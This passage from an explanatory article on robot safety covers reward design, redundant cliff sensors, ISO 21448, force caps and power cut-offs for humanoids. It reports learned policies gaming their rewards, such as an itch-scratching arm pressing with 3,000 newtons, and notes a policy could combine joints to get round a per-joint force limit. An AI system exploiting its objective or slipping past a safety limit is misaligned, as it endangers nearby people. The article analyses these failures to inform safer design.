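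Some methods have a second model judge success from images, which removes the need for a benchmark score, but force is hard to see in images. The human raters' judgements of success correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, 0.36 on the assistive tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. The researchers recommend giving the judging model measurements such as speed as well as images. Some camera views also hid the outcome the model was supposed to judge, which the researchers noticed only because people watched the videos.

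An automated loop optimises twice. It trains a policy on each reward function, then picks the reward function whose policy scored best. Because it tries far more reward functions than a person testing four in an hour, a flaw in the final score has many more chances to influence the robot.

### Second sensors for fixed rules

A fixed rule has no objective to rewrite, but its designer can add a second sensor that works on a different principle. The designer must then decide what happens when the two sensors disagree. Suppose a vacuum has an infrared and an ultrasonic cliff sensor whose errors are independent. The first two rows of this table give their invented error rates.

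| Rule | Edges missed | Needless stops on dark rugs |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared alone | 1% | 5% |
| Ultrasound alone | 2% | 4% |
| Stop if either sensor reports a drop | 0.02% | 8.8% |
| Stop only if both do | 3% | 0.2% |

A robot that stops when either of two sensors reports an obstacle misses far fewer obstacles but makes more needless stops. Requiring both reports greatly reduces needless stops but causes the robot to miss more obstacles. Stopping on either report makes sense for a vacuum, because stopping too often only leaves some dust. The choice is harder for a car's emergency brake, because a needless stop can cause a rear-end crash. The designer can also treat disagreement between the sensors as a separate case, in which the machine slows down and takes another reading from a different position.

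ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without any fault, which include most misfires. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic malfunctions. The Cruise taxi's decision to pull over falls under ISO 21448, since Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault. Developers following ISO 21448 are meant to look for situations in which a correctly working system would be dangerous, then reduce the risk from those they know about and the likelihood of others they haven't discovered. This addresses the right problem, but developers still have to imagine a case such as a pedestrian thrown from the next lane, or drive enough miles to encounter one.

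### Limits outside the controller

A designer can also let the controller choose any action and have a separate device block the dangerous ones. For example, a motor driver that limits current also limits how hard an arm can push. A 100-newton limit would have prevented the itch-scratching arm from pressing with 3,000 newtons, whatever reward function it had learned from, and would have required no information about itches or patients.

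A person operating a robot arm with a force cap of 100 newtons will rarely use all of it, but an optimising controller may press with 100 newtons all the time if pressing harder scores slightly more. The designer therefore has to choose a cap that would be acceptable as a continuous force, which may be too low for other jobs, such as helping a patient sit up.

The effect of the limit also depends on whether the policy trained with it. A policy trained without the limit may rely on a strong push to regain balance, and the robot may fall when the limit prevents that push. Training with the limit can teach the policy to recover within it, but can also teach it to exploit any gap. For instance, if the limit applies to each joint separately, the policy could combine several joints to press harder.

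A limit that depends on a sensor can misfire like any other fixed rule. It can also act late. The rule that finally stopped the Cruise taxi acted late because it was designed to detect a different problem.

### When cutting the power is unsafe

The simplest outside limit is a switch that cuts the power. It suits a wheeled robot, which rolls to a halt or stops on its brakes. A 35-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre a second has ½ × 35 × 1² = 17.5 joules of kinetic energy to lose.

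A humanoid of the same weight has more energy than that while standing still. If it is 1.32 metres tall, like the Unitree G1, and its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall to the floor releases about 35 × 9.8 × 0.66 ≈ 226 joules. If it fell stiffly, like a pole, its head would hit the floor at about √(3 × 9.8 × 1.32) ≈ 6.2 metres a second, or 22 kilometres an hour. Its joints would probably go slack and fold, which would slow the head, but the 35-kilogram robot would still land on anyone beside it.

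A humanoid could instead crouch or sit before switching off. To do that, it needs power, working sensors and a controller that can still balance, and a fault in one of these may be the reason someone pressed the switch. A timer outside the controller could allow two seconds for sitting down and then cut the power regardless. That would limit how long a malfunctioning robot could thrash, though it could still break someone's nose in that time. Once the robot is on the floor, there is little reason to keep the power on. A switch that people could work from a distance would therefore have helped at the Beijing conference, where the robot was already on its back.

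The usual safety rule that removing power makes a machine safe needs changing for robots that balance, because they can fall when they lose power. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that key safety standards have adapted more slowly than the technology has advanced. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, including handling falls and hardware failures, and fewer dealt with standards.

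### Better objectives or outside limits

One argument for relying on better objectives is that limits only rule out certain actions. No reasonable limit on force or speed would have stopped the arm that learned to open the wrong drawer, and a speed limit would not have stopped the Roomba that reportedly reversed around a room. Safety rules can also cause harm, as Cruise's rule for pulling over did.

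The evidence on designers supports the opposing view, that no objective should be trusted without an outside limit. More than half of a group of trained people failed to specify a task using four numbers, and none of the nine driving rewards required a car to be even as safe as a drunk teenage driver. Skalse and colleagues' proof also suggests that it is very hard to find a useful proxy that is safe under every policy. A cap on force still works if the objective is wrong, the training did not include people, or the policy fails.

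The better choice depends on the harm. An outside limit should come first where a simple sensor can measure the danger without reference to the task, as with force, speed or leaving a permitted area, because the limit doesn't rely on the designer having written a good objective. If the danger is that the robot neglects its job, limits help little and the designer has to improve the objective. Neither remedy works well for some harms. A humanoid that flails while it walks may frighten people without exceeding any limit. The two raters easily recognised such movement as unnatural, but a designer would still have to turn that judgement into something the robot can measure.

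None of the reward-design studies described here compared the two remedies on the same robot. The simulated itch-scratching arm would be a good first test. Researchers could train it with its original reward, with an added penalty for force, with a force cap outside the controller, and with both, then record how often it relieves the itch and how hard it presses.
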